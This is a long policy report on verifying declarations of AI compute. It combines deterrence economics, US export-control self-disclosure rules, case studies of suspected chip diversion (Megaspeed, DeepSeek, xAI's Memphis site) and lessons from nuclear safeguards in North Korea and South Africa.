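In a hypothetical case with an invented gain, fine and detection rate, an owner could gain $8 million by hiding 2,000 H100s but would have a 10% chance of being caught and fined $100 million. The expected penalty is $10 million, so the owner does better to declare the chips. If the value of the hidden compute rises tenfold, to $80 million, the same expected penalty is far too small to deter the owner. The authority would have to raise the chance of detection above 80% or the fine above $800 million. At $30,000 each, the chips cost only $60 million, and a small owner might be unable to pay a fine more than thirteen times as large.

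A tenfold rise is plausible, because a treaty that restricted compute would make the remaining supply scarcer and hidden chips more valuable. Better algorithms would have a similar effect, and Harack and colleagues assume that rapid progress could greatly increase what a given amount of compute can do. Legal penalties may not keep up. The maximum civil fine for an American export violation is a fixed sum (about $365,000 in 2024) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $60 million sale of H100s, the maximum is $120 million, and at a 10% chance of detection the expected fine is $12 million. The maximum would rise with the price of the chips, but not with the value of what someone secretly trained on them.

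Besides imposing fines, the government can revoke an exporter's licences or forbid it to export controlled goods at all. A cloud company that depends on American chips might fear losing its supply more than any fine. The threat of losing supply is less effective against an owner that already has all the chips it needs.

The economists Kaplow and Shavell (1994) show in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that inspectors' mistakes weaken the deterrent in two ways. Suppose that inspectors visit 20% of owners and that the fine is again $100 million. If they miss the hidden chips on 30% of visits, a cheat expects to pay $14 million instead of $20 million. If they also wrongly accuse an honest owner on 10% of visits, an honest owner expects to pay $2 million. Hiding chips then adds only $12 million to an owner's expected fines, so every owner who stood to gain between $12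 million and $20 million would now find it worthwhile. Fining people heavily for mixing up units would weaken the deterrent in the same way as false accusations.

For states, G and F are mostly not sums of money. Other parties may punish a violation by retaliating or leaving the agreement, but a violator may doubt that they will leave if doing so would also hurt them. Leaders who believed that a secret training run could give their country a decisive military advantage might accept a very high chance of being caught. The condition still describes their choice, but nobody outside the government can estimate its values with much confidence.

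### Who volunteers

Voluntary reporting attracts owners who have little to lose by telling the truth. Suppose that 90 of 100 owners have nothing to hide and 10 have undeclared clusters. Eighty of the honest owners join a voluntary register, and so does one of the 10, perhaps as cover. An auditor who checked all 81 members would find one false report, a rate of about 1%, even though 10% of all owners have undeclared clusters. The other nine owners with undeclared clusters would be among the 19 who never joined.

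A clean audit of a voluntary register is therefore weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Small rewards for joining, such as the refundable deposit on each chip, would mostly bring in honest owners who had not yet registered. Inspectors could still use the register to decide where to look, since in this example nearly half of the owners missing from it have something to hide.

### Can a government read silence as bad news?

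In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that under certain conditions a sceptical audience can lead everyone to disclose voluntarily. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose five owners have 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 unlicensed chips. Each can open its records to the government or say nothing, but none can fake the records, and each wants the government to believe its number is as low as possible. The government starts by assuming that a silent owner has the average number, 2,000. The owners with 0 and 1,000 chips have fewer than that, so they open their records. The average among those still silent is now 3,000, so the owner with 2,000 opens its records too. That raises the average to 3,500, so the owner with 3,000 does the same. Only the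 owner with 4,000 stays silent, and the government can infer its number from its silence.

The process stops early if owners have another reason to avoid disclosure. Suppose that opening the records also exposes trade secrets, and that each owner dislikes this as much as being thought to have 1,200 more chips than it does. The owners with 0 and 1,000 chips still disclose. The owner with 2,000 would lower the government's estimate by only 1,000, so it stays silent, as do the owners with 3,000 and 4,000. The government's best guess for each of the three is then 3,000. That is too high for the owner with 2,000 and too low for the one with 4,000, which benefits from being grouped with owners that have fewer chips.

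Silence for innocent reasons has a similar effect. An operator may not know who its tenant's ultimate parent is, or may have missed the deadline. Suppose that two-thirds of honest owners stayed silent, about the same share as in the EU's first round of data-centre reporting, and that every dishonest owner did. A dishonest owner would then be only one and a half times as likely to stay silent as an honest one. A government that initially thought 10% of owners were hiding something should raise its estimate for a silent owner to about 14%, which is hardly enough to justify a raid.

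For compute, though, the most doubtful assumption is that owners cannot lie. Grossman and Milgrom were describing disclosures that the audience can verify, such as a warranty. If nobody checks the forms, the owner with 4,000 unlicensed chips will write zero, and its report will look the same as one from an owner that truly has none. Treating silence as suspicious therefore helps the authority only to the extent that it can also check what owners report.

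The November 2026 export rule builds this scepticism into law by presuming the worst when a data centre does not provide information about its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the consequence more mildly, as a "red flag" that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. On either reading, a data centre that is unable to answer is treated the same as one that refuses. An operator bound by a strict confidentiality law could lose its supply of chips, as could one hiding a Chinese tenant, so the rule does not help the government tell the two apart.

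### Lower penalties for owners who come forward

Once an owner has hidden something, the threat of a penalty gives it little reason to confess, because confessing would bring the full penalty at once. Kaplow and Shavell show how a reduced penalty for confessing can change that. With a $100 million fine and a 10% chance of detection, a violator who stays silent faces an expected fine of $10 million. If the fine for confessing is slightly less than that, a violator who cares only about the expected fine will confess.

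Confessions hardly change deterrence, because breaking the rule costs about $10 million either way, but they save money on enforcement. Suppose there are 1,000 owners, 100 of them violators, and inspectors visit one in ten at $200,000 per visit. Without confessions, they make 100 visits. If all the violators confess, inspectors need to visit only a tenth of the other 900, which saves ten visits and $2 million. The authority must keep making the remaining 90 visits, because the 10% chance of inspection is what gives violators a reason to confess.

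The charge for confessing also must not be too low. If it were only $1 million, any owner who could gain more than that would break the rule and then confess. The right discount depends on how much the authority already knows. It is 90% of the fine when the chance of detection is 10%, but it should fall to 40% if investigators have enough evidence to make detection 60% likely. Kaplow and Shavell also find that, when violations vary in size, the authority should concentrate its checks on people who claim to have done nothing wrong. For AI compute, this would mean inspecting an owner who declares no unlicensed chips more often than one who admits to 4,000.

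The model doesn't fit hidden chips perfectly, because its violators have already had their benefit when they decide whether to confess, whereas an owner of undeclared chips would have to give up future use of them. Suppose the expected penalty for hiding the chips is $10 million. If their future use is worth $8 million, the owner won't confess if the charge for confessing is above $2 million. If it is worth $80 million, even a free pardon is not enough. Leniency therefore works best early, before the owner has come to depend on the hidden compute. A treaty could begin with a period in which owners declare existing chips without penalty. This would weaken deterrence only slightly, provided that nobody expected the offer to be repeated.

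Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why people often don't report their own violations. The discount for reporting may be too small, they may underestimate the danger, or they may know that their violation is unusually well hidden. An owner who puts its chance of detection at 2% expects to pay only $2 million of a $100 million fine, so it will ignore an offer designed for the average violator.

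### What American exporters gain by confessing

US export control gives companies an incentive to report their own violations. WTTL's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy* quotes the US government describing the choice to companies as a "risk calculus", with lower penalties if they disclose and the risk of higher ones if they stay silent. The current terms are set out in a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024). In cases the bureau does not consider egregious, the starting figure for the fine is at most half the value of the transaction if the company disclosed the violation, and at most the full value if it did not.

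Under Kaplow and Shavell's condition, halving the fine for self-reporting attracts only a company that thinks it has at least a 50% chance of being caught. If the company thought the chance was 10%, the fine for reporting a $100 million sale would have to fall from $50 million to $10 million. The bureau can raise or lower the starting figure, and since 2024 it has treated a deliberate decision to conceal a significant violation as a reason for a heavier penalty. If companies that stayed silent faced the legal maximum of twice the transaction's value, reporting would become worthwhile at a 25% chance of detection.

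Before September 2024, the starting fine on a $100 million sale could be no more than $125,000 with disclosure and $250,000 without it, so a large company could have treated either as a minor expense. The new terms raised the fines sharply, but the starting fine without disclosure is still twice the fine with it. Based on the starting fines alone, a company must therefore think detection just as likely as before for disclosure to make financial sense. The heavier penalty for deliberately not disclosing a violation strengthens the incentive to disclose, but it applies only if the company has discovered the violation, which could discourage companies from checking closely.

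Companies can report minor errors in a short account, combine a quarter's mistakes in one submission and generally expect an answer within 60 days. A compute register would need a similar process for wrong units and late updates. Otherwise, honest owners might leave small errors uncorrected for fear of starting an investigation.

Serious cases can also be crimes. Since March 2026, the Justice Department has promised not to prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses a violation, cooperates fully and puts things right, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Previously, it presumed that such a company would get a non-prosecution agreement with no criminal fine, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies To Export Control* (2026). Rosenbaum and colleagues warn that disclosing only to the Bureau of Industry and Security generally earns no credit with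 the Justice Department, so a company that wants that credit has to disclose to both.

Bosch was the first company to benefit from the new policy in a national-security case. It escaped prosecution, but the bureau fined it about $36 million, half the value of the sales. It also had to give up its $11.4 million profit, although Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026) puts the actual payment at about $3.6 million, which the bureau deducted from the fine. Bosch therefore paid roughly three times its profit. If it had kept quiet and faced a 10% chance of detection, its expected fine would have been about $7 million, assuming a penalty equal to the full value of the sales. But the threat of prosecution must have mattered a great deal, and Bosch's real chance of detection may have been much higher than 10%, because several other companies had already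 raised the licensing question with it.

Gibson Dunn's *BIS Final Rule on Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) calls reporting one's own export violations a "fact-dependent decision", not an automatic one. Exyte, which builds chip factories, still paid $1.5 million after reporting itself, though the legal maximum was over $5 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). The law firm Troutman suggests that companies may prefer to deal with problems internally if the government punishes such disclosures more aggressively.

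The policy is also better suited to mistakes than to deliberate fraud. Bosch qualified partly because its violations were not wilful, so the companies that come forward are likely to be those whose violations were less deliberate. Mondaq's *Justice Department Declination Of Prosecution Reinforces Positive Impact Of Self-Disclosure* (2026) adds that the decision protects no individuals and that the department can reopen the case if new information emerges. A manager who had knowingly signed a false chip declaration could save the company a great deal of money by confessing, but could go to prison as a result.

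## What happened when reports about AI chips were checked?

Bosch reported its own violations to the American authorities, but doubts about a company's report more often begin when somebody compares it with another record. The most detailed public example for AI chips concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing capacity and became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. Nvidia gave American officials a count of Megaspeed's chips in 2025, and Bloomberg journalists compared it with trade data.

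### Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips

Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company, 7Road, and had changed hands twice by November 2023. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 136,000 chips, according to Bloomberg's analysis of Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, summarised in Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). More than half were Blackwell chips, which nobody may ship to China without an American licence. Megaspeed rented capacity to Chinese customers, including Alibaba. Before the rule of November 2026, that was generally legal as long as the chips stayed outside China, so investigators wanted to know whether they had.

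Nvidia's staff visited 12 data centres, owned by eight companies in three countries, and Nvidia sent inventories to the Bureau of Industry and Security. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that everything was in its proper place. Bloomberg then found that the inventories left out about 50,000 chips that Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, the firms that build its chips into servers. The Business Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling* gives this account, reprinting Bloomberg's text.

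Dividing 50,000 by 136,000 may not give the share of Megaspeed's chips that Nvidia missed, because the two figures may not cover the same chips. The Business Times' *Jensen Huang is gone. Nvidia's controls still need explaining* gives both figures but doesn't say that one is part of the other. The 136,000 figure counts imports into two countries, whereas Nvidia inspected sites in three, and the 50,000 figure is a gap in a count of sales. The dates may also differ. In November 2025 alone, Megaspeed imported 17,544 GB300s, a type of Blackwell, worth about $787 million, according to Malaysian data. Any that arrived late in the month would be in the import total but could not have been in an inventory that Nvidia had already finished.

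When Bloomberg asked about the gap, Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had checked additional Megaspeed warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it would not say how many chips it had found. *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, quotes Nvidia as saying that it had by then identified "substantially" all the products, but adds that Nvidia's staff had seen only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres. If more than half of the 136,000 imported chips were Blackwells, more than 68,000 had arrived. Even excluding the November shipment, tens of thousands of Blackwells must have been in storage or elsewhere.

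Storage is a believable explanation. Chips can arrive before a building has power, and Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when an American permit system for the region was due to begin. A buyer who expected chips to become harder to get would stock up. An October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office also describes officials finding export-controlled chips still in boxes. But boxed chips are weak evidence either way, because both an honest owner waiting for a building and a smuggler waiting for a flight would have them. Checking the serial numbers in each warehouse against the sales records would have been a better test.

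Nvidia told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's hardware, another discrepancy that warehouses can't explain. Nvidia declined to comment. It was not necessarily wrong, because an operator that only rents out space may not know who owns the servers its tenants install.

The trade data could also be wrong, because shippers fill in customs entries themselves and a chip that crosses two borders may appear twice. Bloomberg reported no clear evidence that Megaspeed's chips had gone to China, and Epoch AI says only that Bloomberg's reporting "insinuates" that the company's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. The case against Nvidia's count is stronger than the case against Megaspeed, because Nvidia said that the missing chips were in additional warehouses and so in effect conceded that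 the count it had sent to officials was incomplete.

Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips would normally be more trustworthy than Megaspeed's own word because it came from a third party, but Nvidia had a large stake in the result. If it had found chips missing, it could have lost its biggest customer in the region and strengthened the case for tighter export rules.

### What the American government has and has not found

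The Commerce and Justice departments published a joint statement about the Megaspeed case on 17 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the statement says that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed on site with the Singaporean authorities in June 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the same month, and the Justice Department later took charge of a criminal investigation. Hindustan Times quotes the departments' promise to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which leaves open whether there was any.

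On this timeline, Nvidia decided not to sell to Megaspeed about five months before it assured the public that the company's chips were in place. More than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips still reached Megaspeed in the eight months after July 2025, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. The GB300s imported in November could account for most of that sum. Nvidia's chips reach many buyers through other firms, so blocking a buyer on its own list is of limited use unless those firms block the buyer too.

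Reuters later examined Megaspeed's internal records, which Exame's *Unidade da Alibaba aparece em acordos de US$ 13,3 bi* (2026) describes. They contain 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 worth about $13.3 billion combined, but many of the deals overlap, so this is not a total of completed sales. One order was for 249 GB300 units at $804 million. If each unit was a standard rack of 72 chips, Megaspeed ordered 17,928 chips at about $44,850 each. The November customs figures give almost the same number of chips and the same price per chip. The two records may or may not describe the same goods, but such close agreement between a buyer's private paperwork and a customs record makes both easier to believe. The internal records do not identify every user of the computing capacity or show that any hardware reached China.

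On 23 November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send it American goods. It also listed six related companies, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. Officials will review licence applications under a "presumption of denial" (Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026)). Commerce acted because of the risk that chips would reach unauthorised users. Such a listing is a trade measure and does not prove a crime (Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*).

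Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed also denies diverting chips and says that Singapore's investigation ended in 2026 with no action against it. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complained that it received "limited information or assistance" from American agencies and suppliers when it tried to verify the destination Megaspeed had declared, so it is hard to tell whether the investigation ended without action because Megaspeed was innocent or because the evidence was abroad.

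Megaspeed has also said that inspections by the American and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no violations, according to NDTV Profit. Of these inspections, Bloomberg disputes Nvidia's. Nvidia and Megaspeed gave the same reassurance based on the same visits, so their statements are not two separate pieces of evidence. In November 2026, Megaspeed hired an American law firm to take a full census of its chips. A complete list with serial numbers could still resolve much of the dispute, although Megaspeed is the firm's client.

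The government's own check also had problems. Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that in late 2025 the bureau's staff needed a senior official's approval to contact Nvidia, and that the Justice Department then asked the bureau to pause its work. The bureau says it enforces the rules "strictly by the book". NDTV Profit adds that these events do not establish that Nvidia received favourable treatment.

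### What borrowers told their lenders in Shanghai

In November 2026, Bloomberg reported on another set of documents, in which Chinese companies had described their AI hardware to borrow money. One company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had offered a GB300 rack as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The site is a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project, and Huang, who founded Megaspeed, has ties to companies that invested in it. A second borrower, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server there. Both the rack and the server use Blackwell chips.

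Shanghai Shuoyao's filing included the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered it in a public warranty database, which listed Gigabyte Technology of Taiwan as the manufacturer and gave a model name that matched a GB300 rack. Gigabyte would not say who had bought the rack or when, so Bloomberg could not trace it past the manufacturer. Shanghai Kezhan had also listed 32 servers with H200 chips but gave no serial numbers, which makes them harder to trace.

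The database is good evidence that Gigabyte built such a rack, but the claim that the rack is in Shanghai depends on what the borrower told the lender. A dishonest borrower could copy the serial number of a machine it doesn't own, so loan filings are more likely to exaggerate a fleet than to understate it. That makes them useful for finding hidden chips, because owners who want to hide chips from a regulator seldom have a reason to invent them for a bank.

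A company may tell a lender what it would never tell a regulator because the two can use the information differently. A bank that accepts a server as security wants to be able to identify and seize it if the borrower defaults, so it has good reason to ask for the model and serial number. The borrower gets a loan in return, but if it told the US Commerce Department about the same server, it would gain nothing and might lose its supply of parts and repairs. Lying to the bank would risk trouble with Chinese courts, while American export law is hard to enforce against a Chinese company that stays in China. Some of the lenders had ties to the Chinese government, and Bloomberg concluded that some financial institutions knew restricted hardware was entering the country and were willing to lend against it.

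Such records may become more common. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2026 that he wanted the company's computing hardware to become a "financeable asset" (Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Wants AI Chips To Be A 'Financeable Asset'*). Customers can also take chips as collateral. According to a person familiar with the deal cited by The Business Times, Apex had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity and held some of their assets as collateral. But once borrowers realise that outsiders read such filings, they may leave out the serial numbers or pledge something else.

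The filings cover only pledged hardware, and the site's developers reportedly planned for as many as 800,000 servers. The filings also do not show how the rack reached China. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted the rack, although Megaspeed used an image of the project in a 2024 presentation to investors.

In May 2025, a shipment worth $11 million flew from Malaysia to Shanghai with Shanghai Kezhan as the recipient. The customs form described the goods as "storage chassis", the metal frames that hold storage equipment, and an official who read only that description would have had no reason to stop the shipment. But the form also listed the product code for computing servers and a price of $264,108 per unit. That price is far too high for a chassis and within the normal range for a server with Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200.

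### False papers and false serial numbers

Inspectors can be deceived even when they visit the building. In December 2024, The Information reported that Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell, two large server makers, to spot-check customers in South-East Asia. Five people involved in smuggling told the publication they had escaped detection during recent Super Micro inspections, according to a Reuters report in Aporrea (2024). False serial numbers and stand-in equipment had defeated some of the checks. A list of serial numbers like Alder's would be open to the same tricks.

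Court cases give firmer evidence of false paperwork, but they are at different stages. In one American case, a buyer named Hsu signed a plea agreement that describes an initial deal to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million. According to The Wire China, Lenovo says the customer falsified his identity, his paperwork and his assurances that he would follow the rules. The court documents do not indicate that Lenovo took part in the scheme. On paper this was an ordinary domestic sale, so an honest sales record from Lenovo would have listed the chips as being in the United States.

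In a much larger case, American prosecutors announced in March 2026 the arrest of a Super Micro co-founder, whom they accuse of sending $2.5 billion of servers to China through a sham company in South-East Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, and Super Micro is not a defendant (Fortune, 2026). Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers that went to Malaysia. Its home affairs minister said at the time that the authorities did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination (Fortune, 2025).

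Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify where and how they will use them, and to accept in-person inspections. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over an alleged scheme to smuggle 74 Blackwell servers, worth nearly $40 million, to China. If the charges are true, Nvidia's checks could be undermined by its own staff as well as by customers' false statements.

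C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that studies illicit trade, searched trade records for diverted chips and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that had gone to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 per shipment, which is roughly the price of a single server. C4ADS counted only shipments whose documents explicitly mentioned the chips, so it would have missed any that were labelled as something else, such as "storage chassis". It says its figures almost certainly understate the problem.

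### DeepSeek's training run and DeepSeek's fleet

Even an accurate statement from a developer about its compute can mislead, because readers may take the figure as the answer to a different question. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, published a technical report on its V3 model in December 2024. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on all the chips. Assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million.

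Many commentators treated DeepSeek's stated training cost as the whole cost of catching up with American developers. DeepSeek had said in the same report that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded the purchase of the hardware. At $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, eleven times the stated cost of the run.

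An outsider can check whether the figures are plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main phase of training needed about 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for that phase, which is 9.6 × 10⁹ seconds. Each chip would have had to average about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, roughly 34% of an H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, so the chips could easily have achieved this rate.

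This makes the claim believable but does not prove it. Anyone can confirm the model's size because DeepSeek released its weights, but the number of tokens and the chip-hours are DeepSeek's own figures. The calculation also can't show whether DeepSeek used the chips it named. DeepSeek could not legally have bought H100s for use in China, but an H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the total would be almost the same with either chip.

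DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1, a reasoning model built on V3, gave no comparable figure for training cost. A version published in *Nature* that September reported that the additional training, done mainly on 512 H800s, took 147,000 chip-hours, which would cost $294,000 at the same assumed price. The $294,000 excludes the cost of training V3.

Estimates of DeepSeek's whole fleet are much larger. In January 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, including around 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and a larger number of H20s, a much slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with export rules. Others misreported this as 50,000 H100s. An H20 does about 15% as many operations per second as an H100, so 30,000 H20s count as 4,500 H100-equivalents. The fleet SemiAnalysis estimated would then come to about 24,500 H100-equivalents,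 about half the misreported figure.

| Quantity | Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used to train V3 | 2,048 H800s | DeepSeek |
| Compute for that run | 2.788 million chip-hours | DeepSeek |
| Additional compute for R1 | 147,000 chip-hours | DeepSeek |
| Hopper chips available to DeepSeek and High-Flyer | About 50,000 | SemiAnalysis |

Both sets of figures can be right. A fleet of 50,000 chips provides 438 million chip-hours in a year, and the V3 run would have used about 0.6% of them. The rest could have gone to experiments, other models and answering users' questions. DeepSeek itself had described a cluster of 10,000 older A100 chips in a 2024 paper, so its publications already showed that it owned more than 2,048 chips.

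Fortune reported in March 2025 that the United States was investigating whether DeepSeek had evaded chip controls with the help of third parties in Singapore. In June 2025, an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies to obtain more. Nvidia replied that its own review found that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The official did not publish the evidence, and Nvidia had an interest in showing that buyers had not evaded the controls on its chips. Even if the official was right about the H100s, DeepSeek could have trained V3 on the 2,048 H800s it described.

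### xAI's power supply in Memphis

American developers' claims have met similar doubts. On 22 July 2024, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI had started training at its new Memphis data centre with 100,000 H100s. An eight-chip server draws about 10 kW at full power, so 100,000 chips would need about 125 MW. The local grid connection supplied only about 8 MW at the time, enough for roughly 6,400 chips.

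An analyst who counted only grid power would have underestimated the number of working chips at the site. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis first put the number in the thousands, then raised his estimate to about 32,000 after accounting for mobile generators parked outside, which could provide another 35 MW. That was still far below the 100,000 Musk had announced. By October 2024, Nvidia was describing the cluster as having 100,000 chips, so Musk may have announced the full number before xAI had finished installing them. The timing could matter to a regulator with a reporting threshold, because a statement could be false when made but true a few months later.

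The generators then led to a dispute over permits. In January 2025, xAI applied to the county health department for a permit to run 15 gas turbines. That spring, the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group opposed to the turbines, published aerial photographs showing 35, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were running and that xAI was storing the rest. Thermal images the group took in April showed at least 33 giving off heat. In July 2025, the county approved permanent use of 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 MW.

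The photographs contradicted the mayor more clearly than they contradicted xAI. The company and local officials maintained that temporary turbines needed no permit during their first year, so the permit application was not meant to list every turbine on the site. Anyone who used it to estimate the site's power supply would have missed more than half of the turbines.

Thermal images show that turbines are hot, but not how much power they supply or what uses it. At the 9 MW per 5,000 chips in Alder's declaration, 420 MW could support about 230,000 H100s. xAI might have had fewer if some turbines were running at low power or as backup, or more because the site also drew power from the grid. The images were much better evidence against the claim that 20 turbines were idle than for any particular chip count.

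### The reports that nobody checked

Journalists and officials did not choose these cases at random. Megaspeed attracted attention because a young company with little cash had imported billions of dollars' worth of chips, and DeepSeek did because its results surprised investors. The environmental group was already fighting xAI's turbines.

Checking mainly the reports that look suspicious can make false reports seem far more common than they are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 companies file false reports. Investigators check 40% of the false ones, because something about them looks odd, and 2% of the honest ones. They examine 20 false reports and 19 honest ones, so about half of the reports they check are false, although only 5% of all reports are. The other 30 false reports go unnoticed and are missing from the investigators' published cases.

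The known methods of deception are those that failed at some point or that a participant later described, because a successful concealment would leave no public case. The Shanghai rack, for example, was discovered because a borrower wrote its serial number in a filing. An owner who paid cash would have left no such filing.

Most of the statements in these cases were also informal. Musk posted on social media, DeepSeek wrote a research paper, and Nvidia reported on a customer's chips. None of these was a declaration of all an owner's chips under a law that punished omissions. Owners making such a declaration may report more accurately, or may hide false claims better. To estimate how often owners misreport, an authority would have to check a random sample of declarations, including those nobody had reason to doubt. No government has yet published such an audit for AI chips.

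## How truthful have declarations been in arms control and taxation?

Tax authorities audit random samples of returns, and arms inspectors have spent decades checking what governments declare about their weapons. The weapons cases are closer to a treaty on compute, because a state makes the declaration and may have a great deal to hide, but the tax audits provide much better statistics.

### North Korea's 100 grams of plutonium

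A country that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It first sends the agency an initial report of all its nuclear material, which inspectors check for correctness and completeness. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews by an American government laboratory, former inspectors recall how they settled on those two words in the early 1990s, after debating whether correctness already implied completeness.

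North Korea sent its initial report to the International Atomic Energy Agency on 4 May 1992. It said it had separated plutonium in only one campaign, in the spring of 1990, and had obtained about 100 grams, too little for even a crude bomb, from a few damaged fuel rods.

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians had handled the purified metal. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes how laboratories used these wipes to work out when the plutonium had been separated. Plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows how long ago the separation took place. By 1992, about 5% of the plutonium-241 separated in 1991 would have decayed, compared with 9% from 1990 and 14% from 1989.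 The samples indicated that plutonium had been separated in all three years.

Two other results contradicted the declaration. The plutonium left in the waste had a different isotopic make-up from the purified plutonium, although both should have come from the same rods. The fuel had also spent longer in the reactor than North Korea claimed. North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought its explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for those in the glove boxes.

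The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not by how much. Inspectors told North Korea in January 1993 that the undeclared plutonium could amount to "grams or kilograms", according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The extra fuel would have yielded a few tens of grams at most if it came from a small research reactor, but could have yielded several kilograms if it came from the main reactor. Estimates that also drew on intelligence went as high as 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons.

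To settle the matter, the agency asked to take samples at two suspected waste sites. Inspectors had already visited one and seen what looked like a one-storey building, but later information indicated that it had another level underground. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the agency was using another country's information. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty on 12 March 1993, and the agency's board found it in non-compliance on 1 April.

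Errors in safeguards reports are common, and the IAEA said at the time that closer investigation normally clears them up. The refusal to let inspectors sample the waste is suspicious, because a country that had merely kept poor records would have had good reason to allow it. But the refusal is weaker evidence than the samples, since governments with nothing to hide also keep foreigners out of military sites.

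### South Africa's operating records

South Africa joined the same treaty in 1991 and declared hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium. The IAEA had to determine whether it had made more. The usual method, comparing the uranium-235 that entered a plant with the amount that left, worked badly because much of the uranium had ended up in depleted waste, which the managers considered almost worthless and had not measured carefully. The IAEA team found an apparent discrepancy, according to the agency's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992).

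The inspectors therefore reconstructed production from the plant's operating records, including its electricity consumption, shutdowns and equipment failures. Safeguards rules required a country to keep such records for only five years, but South Africa had kept many dating back to the mid-1970s. One inspector worked through 15 years of operations with a hand calculator. He told PNNL that he did not yet know the declared figure when he estimated how much the plant could have made. Forensic laboratories in several countries also dated samples of the documents to check that nobody had written them recently to support the declaration.

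By September 1993, further examination had greatly reduced the discrepancy, and the agency considered the declared amount of highly enriched uranium consistent with what the main plant could have produced (IAEA, *The Denuclearization of Africa*, 1993). Such an estimate has a margin of error, so it could not rule out a small hidden quantity.

South Africa had been much less open about what the uranium was for. In 1992, officials told inspectors visiting a building at Vastrap, a target range in the Kalahari Desert, that the air force used the building for storage and as a workshop. In March 1993, South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. Vastrap turned out to have two shafts that South Africa had dug in the 1970s for nuclear tests. The declaration of material appears to have been complete, but it did not reveal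 the weapons programme. An AI company could similarly declare every chip it owns without disclosing what it trained on them.

One former inspector recalls that the country's research reactor could not account for all of its highly enriched uranium, so the agency would itself have had to ask about weapons.

### Syria's declaration, amended 20 times

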